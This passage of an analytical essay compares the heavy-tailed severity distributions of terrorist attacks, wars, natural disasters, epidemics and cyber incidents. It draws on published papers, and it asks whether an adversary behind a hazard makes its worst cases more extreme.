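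More recent work on merging groups has not provided a sharper test. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) allows a to range from 1.0 to 1.5, depending on the conditions of the fighting. It reports a shift to 1.0 after 7 October 2023, when the fighting moved into Gaza's street grid and long-range communication became risky. This shift matches the model, but the match was found after the data were in. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) uses the model to justify fitting only power laws and sets aside how well they fit, so its exponents are not evidence for the model.

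Clauset and Gleditsch's result is some evidence against the merging model, because one would expect groups with more members to form larger cells and carry out deadlier attacks. It doesn't refute the model, which describes the size of the attacking cell, because a large organization may consist mostly of small cells. Clauset and Wiegel add that cells sometimes cooperate across organizations, so the pool of people from which cells form may not match any named group.

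Records of individual plots, including failed ones, could show which model fits better. If planning time drives severity, the logarithm of a plot's potential death toll should rise linearly with the months spent on it, and a should fall wherever policing weakens. If merging drives severity, deaths should rise in proportion to the number of people in the cell, and a should stay near 1.5 regardless of policing. Nobody has assembled such records on a large scale, partly because terrorist groups hide their internal workings.

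### Terrorism as a controlled process

Woo, who built the RMS terrorism model, thinks that in countries with effective security services, the police and intelligence agencies determine the risk more than the terrorists do. Woo calls terrorism there a "control process" and contrasts it with Pakistan, where in his view a compromised intelligence service lets most plots through and the terrorists' own behaviour sets the risk. (Pakistan had the world's highest impact from terrorism in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026).)

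Part of the control comes from how governments react to attacks. Within weeks of 11 September the United States had detained 1,200 Muslim and Arab non-citizens, and over the next five years the FBI conducted more than half a million interviews with Arabs and Muslims. Britain created new offences and expanded its security service after the London bombings. Woo concludes that each successful attack provokes measures that suppress the next, so successful attacks do not occur independently of one another, whereas a simple model of random events would assume that they do.

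The other part is that large plots are hard to keep secret. In Woo's figures, a lone plotter escapes detection 74% of the time, and each additional member multiplies that chance by about 0.74. A plot with ten members therefore has the 5% chance already quoted. Extending the rule to 19 members, the number of hijackers on 11 September, gives a chance of about 1 in 300.

Woo's rule conflicts with the merging-groups model wherever policing is good. If deaths are proportional to the size of the cell and the chance of escaping detection falls by 26% with each additional member, cells of more than about 20 people almost never get to attack, and the power law disappears. Severe attacks in well-policed countries would then have to come from small cells with unusually destructive methods. Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge* reports that lone attackers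 have carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West since 2021. A lone attacker can kill many people, as Anders Breivik did when he murdered 77 in Norway in 2011.

If policing thins the tail, countries with better security services should have a larger a. The 2007 figures show the opposite, with 1.0 in industrialized countries and 1.5 elsewhere. This is weak evidence against Woo, because most of those attacks happened before the security measures that followed 2001, and the missing domestic attacks may distort the comparison. Still, if good policing has a measured effect, it is on the number of attacks and not on the exponent.

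The same issue limits the forecasts, because the databases include only attacks that went ahead. Clauset and Woodard's probabilities therefore hold for the mix of prevention in place between 1968 and 2007. The value of a estimated from past attacks depends on the behavior of both terrorists and police, and a change in either could alter it.

### Whether the risk is small

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue that Western countries greatly overestimate the danger of terrorism. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, they calculate that Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after 11 September, a yearly risk of about 1 in 50 million for each resident. Drowning in a bathtub is far more likely, at about 1 in 725,000.

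Mueller and Stewart reject the explanation that counter-terrorism keeps the death toll low. The authorities stopped 97 of the 124 Islamist plots in the United States up to 2017, but Mueller and Stewart judge that most of the plotters were incompetent. They estimate that the toll might have risen to 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year if the police had left the plotters alone. The extra spending on security would have been justified only if it had prevented more than one attack like 11 September every other year.

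Under Clauset and Woodard's power law, the chance that any one deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people is about 1 in 37,000. If all 97 foiled plots had gone ahead as typical deadly attacks, the chance that at least one would have killed that many is about 0.3%. That chance would be higher if attacks in rich countries have a heavier tail.

The main objection is that averages mislead when one event dominates them. The blog Slate Star Codex raised this objection to a newspaper article that compared terrorism with falling furniture. The article counted only deaths after 11 September, as does Mueller and Stewart's figure of six deaths a year. Similarly, a count of earthquake deaths in Haiti that began on 13 January 2010 would make earthquakes there look harmless, because it would leave out the earthquake that killed about 100,000 people the day before.

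In Mueller and Stewart's table, the yearly risk of being killed by terrorists in the United States is 1 in 4 million for 1970 to 2016, but 1 in 39 million from 2002 onwards. The starting date matters this much because 2,982 of the 3,463 deaths over the whole period, or 86%, occurred in 2001. Both risks are well below the risk from bathtubs, but a much larger attack would reverse the comparison. Slate Star Codex points out that one nuclear attack per century with three million deaths would average 30,000 deaths a year.

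Mueller and Stewart reply that people have predicted such attacks for years and been wrong. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, which implies a 91% chance over the following eleven years. The failure of these forecasts is good evidence against probabilities that high, but it barely counts against a risk of 1% a year. At that rate there would be a 90% chance of eleven years without an attack, and still one attack per century on average.

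Mueller and Stewart also argue that uneven losses don't rule out ordinary risk analysis, since deaths from tornadoes can vary twentyfold from year to year. Whether they are right depends on a. If a is 1.4, attacks at least as large as the one on New York account for about 11% of the expected deaths from attacks that kill 10 or more, so a long worldwide average that leaves them out is only slightly too low. If a is 1.1, they account for 57%, and the same average is far too low. Mueller and Stewart have industrialized countries in mind, and for those the estimate of a for deaths and injuries together is 1.02, with a standard error of 0.09. With an estimate so close to 1, the data cannot show whether the mean is finite, and decades of low casualties are weak evidence that the long-run average is low.

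## Deaths in natural disasters, epidemics and wars

If an adversary made the tail exponent smaller, deaths in terrorist attacks would have a heavier tail than deaths in earthquakes and storms. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits power laws to deaths in disasters between 1900 and 2013 and in three databases of wars. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) collects exponents from earlier research. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyses 565 conflicts since AD 1, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC. These papers report results in three different forms, which the table converts to *a*.

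| Deaths in | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | Hanson | Cirillo and Taleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | | 0.26 (measles, whooping cough) | 0.62 |
| Earthquakes | 0.51 | 0.41 | |
| All disasters | 0.48 | | |
| Wildfires | 0.51 | | |
| Storms | 0.65 | 0.58 (hurricanes) | |
| Wars and conflicts | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 0.81 | | |
| Floods | | 1.35 | |
| Tornadoes | | 1.4 | |
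| Terrorist attacks | | 1.4 | |

Measured by deaths, terrorism has a thinner tail than earthquakes, and wars have about the same tail as earthquakes. An earthquake that kills more than 1,000 people has about a 1 in 10 chance of killing more than 100,000, compared with 1 in 630 if the tail exponent a were 1.4. Terrorist attacks since 1910 were the only human-made events plotted by Chatterjee and Chakrabarti that did not share the common pattern.

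The exponents of passive hazards cover the whole range, however. Floods and tornadoes have about the same exponent as terrorism. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) fits 4,039 observations of deaths from weather and gets a higher exponent, with an a of about 2.2, which implies a finite mean. An analyst therefore can't infer much about a hazard's exponent from whether an adversary is behind it.

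Becerra, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Natural disasters, casualties and power laws*, compared disasters between 1980 and 2005 with armed conflict. They found much smaller exponents for disasters than for terrorism or modern wars, and did not explain the difference. Their result for terrorism agrees with the table, but the table shows about the same exponents for disasters and modern wars.

### What counts as one event

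The disagreement about wars probably comes from what each team counted. Spagat and Johnson, who both worked on the 2006 paper, usually count the deaths in each attack, while most of the figures in the table are totals for a whole war or a whole year of fighting. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) showed that single attacks within a war typically have an a of about 1.5, while whole wars have an a between 0.5 and 0.7.

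The team simulated 1,000 wars to see whether adding up attacks could explain the gap. They gave each war its own exponent a, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then drew its attacks from a power law with that exponent and added up the deaths. When they fitted samples of 100 war totals, the exponents clustered between 0.5 and 0.7, as in real data. The largest simulated wars combined many attacks with an unusually high share of big ones. The lower exponents for war totals follow partly from the assumed spread in a, since about one simulated war in six has an a below 1, and a single attack can cause most of the deaths in such a war.

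The death tolls of individual attacks therefore have nearly the same tail in war and terrorism. If anything, the tail looks thinner in recent fighting. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports values of a mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for 2023 to 2025, falling to about 1.5 in the months of the heaviest battles. Spagat and colleagues point out that the database behind these values records 10 deaths whenever the true number is unknown, which leaves an artificial spike at 10 in the Yemen data.

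An earthquake is a single event in one region, so it is more reasonable to compare it with a single attack than with a war that lasted for years. Adding up the deaths from terrorist attacks by campaign would probably make their tail heavier too, because some groups attack far more often than others.

Datasets on war also differ in what they count as one event. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti counted 1,957 events in a database of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, found 321 conflicts in the same database, lasting 1,833 years in all. Most of the 1,957 events must therefore be single years of a war. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's a of 0.54 is close to the 0.53 that Clauset and colleagues give for whole wars between states since 1823, so counting years instead of wars seems to matter much less than counting attacks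 instead of wars.

For older conflicts, what counts as one war is partly a historian's decision. Cirillo and Taleb mention the Mongol invasions, a single name for campaigns spread over two centuries. Splitting such conflicts every 25 years would produce smaller events, but the choice of 25 years would be arbitrary.

### The same years and the same threshold

The exponents in the first table also come from different periods and thresholds. The terrorism exponent describes attacks that killed at least 12 people, while the earthquake exponent describes earthquakes that killed more than 1,000. *Fifty Years of Peril* (Wilson and Noy, 2022) allows a fairer test because it applies the same rule to both hazards and keeps every event from 1970 to 2019 that killed at least 10 people or injured at least 100.

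They did not estimate a, but their figures give two rough values for it. The first comes from the median, which is 10 · 2^(1/a) for a power law that starts at 10 deaths. The second comes from the largest event. If one event out of N reaches M deaths, a is about ln N / ln(M/10).

| | Natural disasters | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 6,535 | 10,331 |
| Median deaths | 33 | 16 |
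| a implied by the median | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Deaths in the largest event | about 300,000 | at least 1,570 |
| a implied by the largest event | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Terrorism has the thinner tail by either method. The estimates are crude because the injury rule includes some events with fewer than 10 deaths and the second method depends on one event. The values in the last row are higher for both hazards, which suggests that both curves get steeper towards the top, as a lognormal curve does.

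The databases still divide events differently. The 300,000 deaths in the Ethiopian drought of 1983 and 1984 count as one disaster, whereas the terrorism database splits 11 September 2001 into four attacks. Counting the 2,749 deaths in New York as one attack would lower the 1.8 to about 1.6, still far above 0.9.

The thresholds in the first table do not explain the result either. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, the fitted a rises with the threshold. Earthquakes have the higher threshold, so this effect would make their tail look thinner relative to terrorism's, but their fitted tail is still heavier.

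Wilson and Noy also combined deaths, injuries and economic damage into a single measure of years of life lost. The 1976 Tangshan earthquake in China caused the loss of nearly 26 million years, more than the 19 million lost to all terrorism over the whole period.

### Energy released and people killed

Part of the earthquake tail comes from where people live and how they build. Hanson gives an a of about 1 for the energy that earthquakes release, compared with 0.41 for the deaths they cause. If deaths rise as energy to the power c, killing more than x people takes energy of about x^(1/c). The chance of that much energy falls as x^(−1/c), so a for deaths is 1/c. Lowering a from 1 to 0.5 requires a c of 2, which means that doubling the energy quadruples the deaths.

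Hanson suggests that large disasters may kill disproportionately because they disrupt the systems that people rely on, such as food, water and medicine, but adds that the exponents do not prove this. Another possibility is that some disasters strike where many people live. Jo and Ko (2014), in *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster*, modelled a tornado that crosses a grid of places with very unequal populations. If the length of its path has tail exponent b and the populations have tail exponent v, and populations are scattered at random, the tail exponent of the damage is

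a = min(b, v, b · v)

When both tail exponents are above 1, the damage has the heavier of the two tails. When both are below 1, their product is smaller than either exponent, so the damage has a heavier tail than either. Search breadth has the same effect when it varies enormously between attackers. The product no longer applies if the large populations are next to each other.

This model alone does not explain the earthquake figures. The sizes of American cities have an a of about 1.4, and combining that with 1 for energy gives 1. Jo and Ko note that vulnerability may also vary with population, and if bigger places are more vulnerable, the tail becomes heavier. In their data on American tornadoes, a depends strongly on how harm is measured. It is about 1 for people killed or injured and about 0.5 for damage to property and crops.

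Earthquakes measured by energy have a heavier tail than terrorism measured by deaths. The ranking is less clear when earthquakes are measured by financial losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for these losses, a range that includes the exponent for terrorism deaths.

### Epidemics and the limit set by population

The epidemic figures are less certain than those for earthquakes or wars. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. Their standard error implies a 95% range for a of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite or infinite. Corral (2020) reanalysed the same list in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, using a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, and estimated a at 0.34, but a lognormal fitted equally well.

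The list also has large gaps, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485. Cirillo and Taleb tested their estimate by altering and omitting observations, but as Corral objects, resampling a biased list does not remove the bias. Corral therefore repeated the fit for 1485 to 2000, when the record is more even, and the exponent hardly changed. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani and colleagues (2021) used a different list, starting in 1600, and got an exponent of 0.71. They measured deaths relative to world population and epidemic length, so their figure is not directly comparable.

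An a below 1 implies an infinite mean, which a finite population rules out. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by transforming the data before fitting. With L as the smallest death toll they consider and H as the world population, they replace each death toll Y with

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y when the death toll is small, and goes to infinity as Y approaches the whole population. They fit a power law to Z, convert the result back to deaths, and calculate what they call the shadow mean. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For wars, with deaths scaled to today's population, it is 37 million, compared with a recorded average of 18 million.

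The shadow mean is higher because the method assumes that the power law continues from the worst event on record to nearly everyone alive. Corral calculated that the transformation moves the Black Death, the largest event on the list, only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million, so the limit has almost no influence on the fit.

How much this assumption matters depends on a. Suppose a power law holds up to a limit of 8 billion deaths. If a is 0.5, about two thirds of expected deaths come from events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If a is 1.4 and the power law starts at 10 deaths, such events account for less than 0.1%. Hanson concludes that most expected deaths from wars, earthquakes and plagues come from events that would kill a large part of the world's population, but warns that the exponents are known only for the range of sizes on record.

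The conclusion cannot be right for earthquakes, because the shaking reaches only one region. Wars and epidemics can spread. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could not affect Australia, whereas a war today could in principle reach everyone. Two hazards can therefore have the same a over the recorded range but very different worst cases.

The same extrapolation problem arises for deliberate epidemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an a of 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks and extends the power law to 5 billion deaths, which gives a probability of about 1 in 70,000 per attack. An earlier fit to only 19 attacks gave the same value of a. With so few attacks, the 95% range for a is about 0.3 to 0.7, so the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 800 to 1 in 6 million. It is also unclear whether to use the record of attacks or that of natural epidemics,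 because the number of deaths in an epidemic depends largely on how far it spreads, whoever started it. If deliberate epidemics had the same distribution of sizes as natural ones, intent would change how often they happen but not a.

### Why wars have a heavier tail than terrorism

Police try to stop terrorist plots, and their work prevents deaths. In a war, however, both sides attack, and the best response to an attack is often a bigger one, so much of each side's effort causes deaths. States also have far more resources than terrorist groups, and no authority can arrest them.

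Clauset and colleagues used annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become large. They found that large wars had usually escalated, rather than started with intense fighting or lasted unusually long. From one year of a war to the next, deaths have about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Falls of the same size are about as likely.

This can produce a power law even though rises and falls balance. If a war has a chance p of ending each year, and λ is independent from year to year, the tail exponent is the value of a that solves

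(1 − p) · E[λ^a] = 1

where E stands for the average. Suppose p is 0.5, which is about right for wars between states, since they last 2.1 years on average. If deaths are equally likely to triple or to fall to a third each year, a is 1.2. If they are equally likely to rise or fall tenfold, a is 0.57. Real wars usually change less than that in a year, with occasional much larger jumps, so the example shows only that bigger swings make the tail heavier.

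The tail also depends on p, the chance of ending. In the tenfold case, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 raises a from 0.57 to 0.90. An outside power able to end wars early would therefore thin the tail, much as arrests do in the planning-time model of terrorism, where a = r/g.

When Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars without escalation, they got too few large wars between states. Adding escalation brought the simulated wars close to the historical sizes, and the match improved when deaths could change twice a year. But the evidence for wars between states is indirect. The annual data cover only 22 of them, so the researchers used escalation factors from civil wars and made the starting size 20 times larger.

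Once a civil war passes about 500 battle deaths a year, it tends to become less deadly, but the team found no such tendency in large wars between states. They suggest this is because states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and draw in allies, while a civil war has to draw mainly on the people and resources of one country. The average war between states since 1946 has killed about 93,000 people in battle, compared with 21,000 for the average civil war.

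This comparison supports the resource explanation more than the policing one. Rebels in a large civil war have often escaped police control, yet their wars still tend to shrink. Terrorist groups usually have few resources and also face the police, so either factor could explain their thinner tail.

Civil wars in which rebels act like a state could help separate the two explanations. Clauset and colleagues expect such wars to escalate more, and name the American and Chinese civil wars as tests. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle from 1946 onwards, while the median for civil wars since then is 684 battle deaths. That fits the prediction, but the Chinese war was already known to be one of the largest, so a proper test would have to identify state-like rebels before looking at the death tolls.

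## Data breaches and software failures, with and without an attacker

Earthquakes and terrorist attacks differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the gap between their exponents to intent alone. Cyber losses allow a closer comparison, because the same databases and networks fail when a criminal breaks in and when an employee makes a mistake. If adversaries make the tail heavier, malicious incidents should have a smaller exponent than accidental ones.

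Researchers measure these losses in money or in the number of records exposed, such as card numbers, medical files and other personal details. Most use one of three databases. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), an American non-profit, lists publicly reported data breaches. Advisen, a commercial data firm, covers cyber incidents of all kinds but includes the financial loss for only about 5% of them. The software company SAS collects business losses above $100,000, and researchers have to search its descriptions to find the cyber incidents.

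The number of records exposed is an imperfect measure of harm. The PRC list includes cases where a company left a large amount of data exposed but, by luck, nobody exploited it. A negligent breach may therefore do less harm than a malicious one of the same size.

### Where the heavy tail comes from

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 thefts and leaks of personal records between 2000 and 2008. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 records followed a power law with an exponent a of 0.7 ± 0.1. Under that power law, 1 in 25 of these breaches exceeds about 7 million records, and the mean size is infinite. The exponent stayed the same while breaches became far more frequent, and it was similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

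Their explanation doesn't depend on what attackers want. They found that the largest breaches grow with the number of employees, S, roughly as S^1.3. The sizes of organizations follow a power law of their own, with an a of about 1. A breach of more than V records therefore needs an organization with at least about V^(1/1.3) employees, and the chance of that falls as

P(breach > V) ∝ V^(−1/1.3) = V^(−0.77)

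This matches 0.7 to within the margin of error. The match holds only if a breach is about as likely to expose most of an organization's records as only a few. If this explanation is right, the tail is heavy because a few organizations hold enormous amounts of data, and carelessness would produce much the same tail as theft.

Later research found that the tail was getting heavier. According to *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (2016), the tail exponent *a* fell steadily from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. By 2015, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. With the 2007 exponent and the same upper limit, the chance would have been 4%.

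That upper limit was about 200 million records, and the researchers expected it to grow by half within five years. It was already far too low, because attackers had taken the details of 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013. When Yahoo finally disclosed the full number in 2017, the largest known breach became 15 times the estimated limit.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, then separated breaches by cause. They used 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. For attacks by outside hackers, *a* fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Accidental disclosures, thefts by insiders and lost or stolen hardware showed no clear trend and were less extreme.

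This is the best evidence that attackers make the tail heavier, but the team did not adjust for how much data each victim held. Large web companies accounted for about 72% of the records that hackers took and 81% of those that organizations disclosed by accident. They accounted for only 0.1% of the records on lost or stolen hardware, since a laptop rarely holds a whole customer database. Part of the difference between causes therefore reflects which data collections each type of breach can expose. The exponent for hacking may also have fallen because online databases grew, rather than because attackers got better at choosing targets.

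### Malicious and negligent breaches of the same kind of data

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) directly compares malicious and negligent breaches, using 2,253 breaches that the PRC had listed between 2005 and September 2015. It classes 781 as malicious, which covers hacking, insider theft and card fraud, and 1,412 as negligent, mostly lost or stolen devices, and files that someone posted or sent to the wrong place.

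The median malicious breach involved 3,141 records, about eight times the median of 383 for negligent breaches. Malicious breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution, while negligent ones fitted a variant that allows extra skew towards large breaches. However, the 95% range for that extra skew includes zero, so the two shapes may not differ. Among breaches of at least 500,000 records, an ordinary lognormal fitted both kinds.

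Attackers caused 93 of those large breaches and carelessness caused 121. Malicious breaches were more likely to be large (12% against 9%), but negligent breaches were almost twice as common.

The lognormal result conflicts less with the earlier power law than it seems. Around a million records, the lognormal curve for malicious breaches falls at about the same rate as a power law with an a of 0.7, and around 100 million records the equivalent a is about 1. The curve also puts only 6% of malicious breaches above 500,000 records, half the actual share. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the largest breaches deviate from the curve.

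They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches, even among the large malicious ones. They grouped hackers with insiders and card fraudsters, which may have hidden the change that Wheatley and colleagues found for hackers alone. They suggest that attackers and defenders improved at about the same rate. In that case, the stability could end quickly if one side began improving faster than the other.

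### Three databases and no consistent difference

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) makes the broadest comparison, applying the same methods to all three databases from the early 2000s onwards. It defines malicious incidents as those that someone, whether a hacker or an employee, started with bad intentions towards the victim. Negligent incidents involved no malicious outsider and included system errors and accidental disclosures. The table gives the paper's preferred estimates of a, with 95% ranges in brackets. The last row covers losses outside computing and serves as a check.

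| Loss measured | Malicious | Negligent | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money (Advisen) | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) | 0.64 (0.33 to 0.94) | Negligent |
| Money (SAS) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) | 1.15 (0.66 to 1.64) | Malicious |
| Accounts affected (Advisen) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.95) | 0.74 (0.35 to 1.14) | Negligent |
| Records (PRC) | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | Malicious |
| Money, non-cyber losses (SAS) | 1.05 (0.79 to 1.30) | 1.11 (0.95 to 1.28) | Malicious |

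The malicious tail is heavier in two of the four cyber comparisons and thinner in the other two, and the ranges overlap in every row. Most of the estimated tail exponents are below 1, which implies an infinite mean with or without an attacker.

Whether malice or negligence has the heavier tail also depends on where the tail starts. When Eling and colleagues chose the threshold by a second standard rule, the result reversed for PRC records, to 0.48 for malicious breaches and 0.44 for negligent ones, and also for Advisen accounts. Judging by the reported ranges, two of the gaps are statistically significant on their own. Malice has the heavier tail in PRC records under the first rule, and negligence does in Advisen's financial losses under the second.

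These estimates can't rule out a real difference. The Advisen estimate for negligent losses is based on 34 incidents, and a true gap of 0.4 in the exponent could easily go undetected. A gap that size would matter, because lowering the exponent a from 0.9 to 0.5 makes a loss of more than 100 times the threshold about six times as likely. But if malice had a large and general effect on the exponent, the difference should at least have the same sign in each database.

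Average losses are no more consistent between the datasets. In Advisen, the mean loss is $17.8 million for malicious incidents and $15.2 million for negligence. In SAS, negligence has the higher mean, at $57.2 million against $27.2 million. Because a is near or below 1, neither comparison is much help in predicting future losses.

Eling and colleagues suggest that negligence might cause extreme breaches because a mistake in an internal process can affect everything the system holds, whereas an attacker usually wants a particular set of data. They admit that the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Their explanation is still a useful objection to the idea that a search for weak points must lead to the largest losses, because a thief looks for the most profitable target and has no reason to maximize the damage.

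The paper is inconsistent about whether the tails are changing. According to the introduction, the malicious tail is getting heavier while the negligent one is steady or getting thinner. According to the results, the malicious tail of financial losses became slightly thinner and the negligent one tended to get heavier. For records, the malicious trend differs between databases, and the negligent tail has become heavier since 2016. The results are the better guide because they follow from the estimates, but the changes are small and the series is noisy. The data can support only the more limited claim in the abstract, that heavy tails persist.

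Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used finer categories in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, which covers 3,792 financial losses from Advisen between 2008 and 2020. The table shows some of these categories.

| Type of incident | Number | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious data breach | 719 | $24.9 million | $530,000 |
| Network or website disruption | 159 | $21.2 million | $180,000 |
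| Extortion | 110 | $0.6 million | $10,000 |
| Error in processing orders or records | 39 | $86.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Error in setting up or upgrading systems | 57 | $18.8 million | $820,000 |
| Accidental disclosure of data | 175 | $1.5 million | $120,000 |

Processing errors, which involve no attacker, have the highest mean and median losses in the table. However, there are only 39 of them, and a few very large losses pull up the mean. The team could not tell whether separate models for each type of incident fitted better than one joint model. Similarly, insurers' categories of cyber incident may do little to help them predict losses, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover*.

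Malavasi and colleagues estimated that a is below 0.5 for most categories, much lower than the 0.90 and 0.64 that Eling and colleagues estimated from the same supplier's data. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference. Malavasi and colleagues plotted estimates across many thresholds, whereas Eling and colleagues used only the largest few dozen losses, which raises the fitted a if the losses are roughly lognormal.

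The tail exponent a depends more on the unit of measurement than on the cause. In the table from Eling and colleagues, a for malicious incidents ranges from 0.43 for records to 0.97 for money. Large breaches cost less per record, so the tail is thinner for money than for records. If cost is proportional to the number of records raised to the power c, the exponent for cost is a/c. Wheatley and colleagues cite estimates of c from 0.76, for breaches of moderate size, down to 0.3 when the data include very large ones. With those values of c, an a of 0.43 for records implies an a between 0.57 and 1.4 for money, a range that includes both of the table's monetary estimates for malicious incidents.

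### More attacks, but not clearly worse ones

Malice has a clearer effect on frequency. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents in Advisen grew exponentially over two decades, apart from a possible dip between early 2018 and the end of 2019. Negligent incidents also grew, but with a longer interruption. In SAS, which includes only losses above $100,000, malicious incidents rose clearly while negligent ones stayed roughly level, so better reporting of small attacks doesn't fully explain the growth in malicious incidents.

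These trends depend on a correction for late reporting. Half of the incidents in Advisen went unnoticed for more than a month, and once noticed, incidents typically took another year and a half to enter the database. Counts for recent years are therefore always too low, so the team estimated the missing incidents from past delays. This kind of correction can be too small if delays are getting longer. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research in California, where regulators learned of 65% of the breaches from early 2012 within two quarters, but took three quarters to learn of the same share from late 2021.

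The balance between malicious and negligent breaches has also changed. Edwards and colleagues counted almost twice as many negligent breaches as malicious ones in the PRC data up to 2015. The version Eling and colleagues used, which runs to 2019, has 3,207 malicious incidents and 1,861 negligent ones. The growth of hacking explains part of this, but the two teams may also have classified some incidents, such as lost laptops, differently.

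Even if a stays the same, the largest of N events typically grows as N^(1/a). Tripling the number of attacks therefore typically makes the largest about 3.4 times as big when a is 0.9, and about 13 times as big when a is 0.43. Advisen has three times as many malicious incidents as negligent ones, so the worst malicious incident would probably be larger even if the two distributions were identical. Someone who looks only at the worst cases on record could easily mistake this difference for a heavier tail.

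The size of a typical malicious loss has not clearly changed. Eling and colleagues found that financial losses became more severe after 2018 in the Advisen data but not in the SAS data, and they concluded that there was no significant trend overall. Their earlier draft, *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2022), reported that losses were shifting towards smaller sizes. One reason they give is that attacks now also hit small firms, which have less to lose.

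More recent figures from one insurer also show no increase. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the number of cyber claims in the first half of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier, and their severity fell by more than half. Claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent, which the company attributes to large firms' spending on security.

If Allianz Commercial is right, defenders have curbed large cyberattacks, much as Woo thinks the police curb large terrorist plots. But a single year is weak evidence when losses are this uneven. Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from an unchanging distribution and found that the total number of exposed records almost quadrupled from one year to the next in about 18% of cases, so a fall by half could just as easily be due to chance.

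### Two software updates that went wrong

Most of these statistics describe incidents at single organizations. *The drivers of cyber risk*, which draws on more than 100,000 incidents, finds that incidents cost more when they hit several organizations at once. It also warns that dependence on cloud services is likely to increase tail risk as the providers become essential to the whole economy. Two of the best-known incidents of this kind spread through software updates, and only one involved an attacker.

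On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program common in Ukraine, to release destructive software known as NotPetya. Once inside a company, it copied itself from machine to machine, and within hours it had reached offices around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that its makers could not control where it went. They seem to have chosen Ukraine as their target, but much of the damage elsewhere spread more like an epidemic than a targeted attack.

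On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The file made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The file could not copy itself, so it reached only CrowdStrike's customers, but almost simultaneously.

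Neither event has an official total. The figures below come from Microsoft, the White House, the affected companies and Parametrix, a firm that insures businesses against outages.

| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | over 110,000 at Maersk, Merck and Mondelez alone | 8.5 million (Microsoft) |
| Estimated cost | over $10 billion (White House) | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft; about $15 billion worldwide (Parametrix) |
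| Recovery | Maersk reinstalled 49,000 machines in ten days | 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online after six days |

By these estimates, the accident affected far more machines than the attack and cost about as much. Both totals are uncertain. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, gave *Wired* the $10 billion figure for NotPetya in 2018, but the six largest company losses that *Wired* listed add up to only about $2.3 billion. Parametrix produced its figures within days of the CrowdStrike outage, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurance against outages.

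Neither event was exceptional compared with those covered in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. It puts the total cost of cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, adjusted for inflation. The average was $13.1 billion, which implies about 25 catastrophes. They have become more frequent, but their average cost has fallen, and the four most recent cost $5.7 billion in total.

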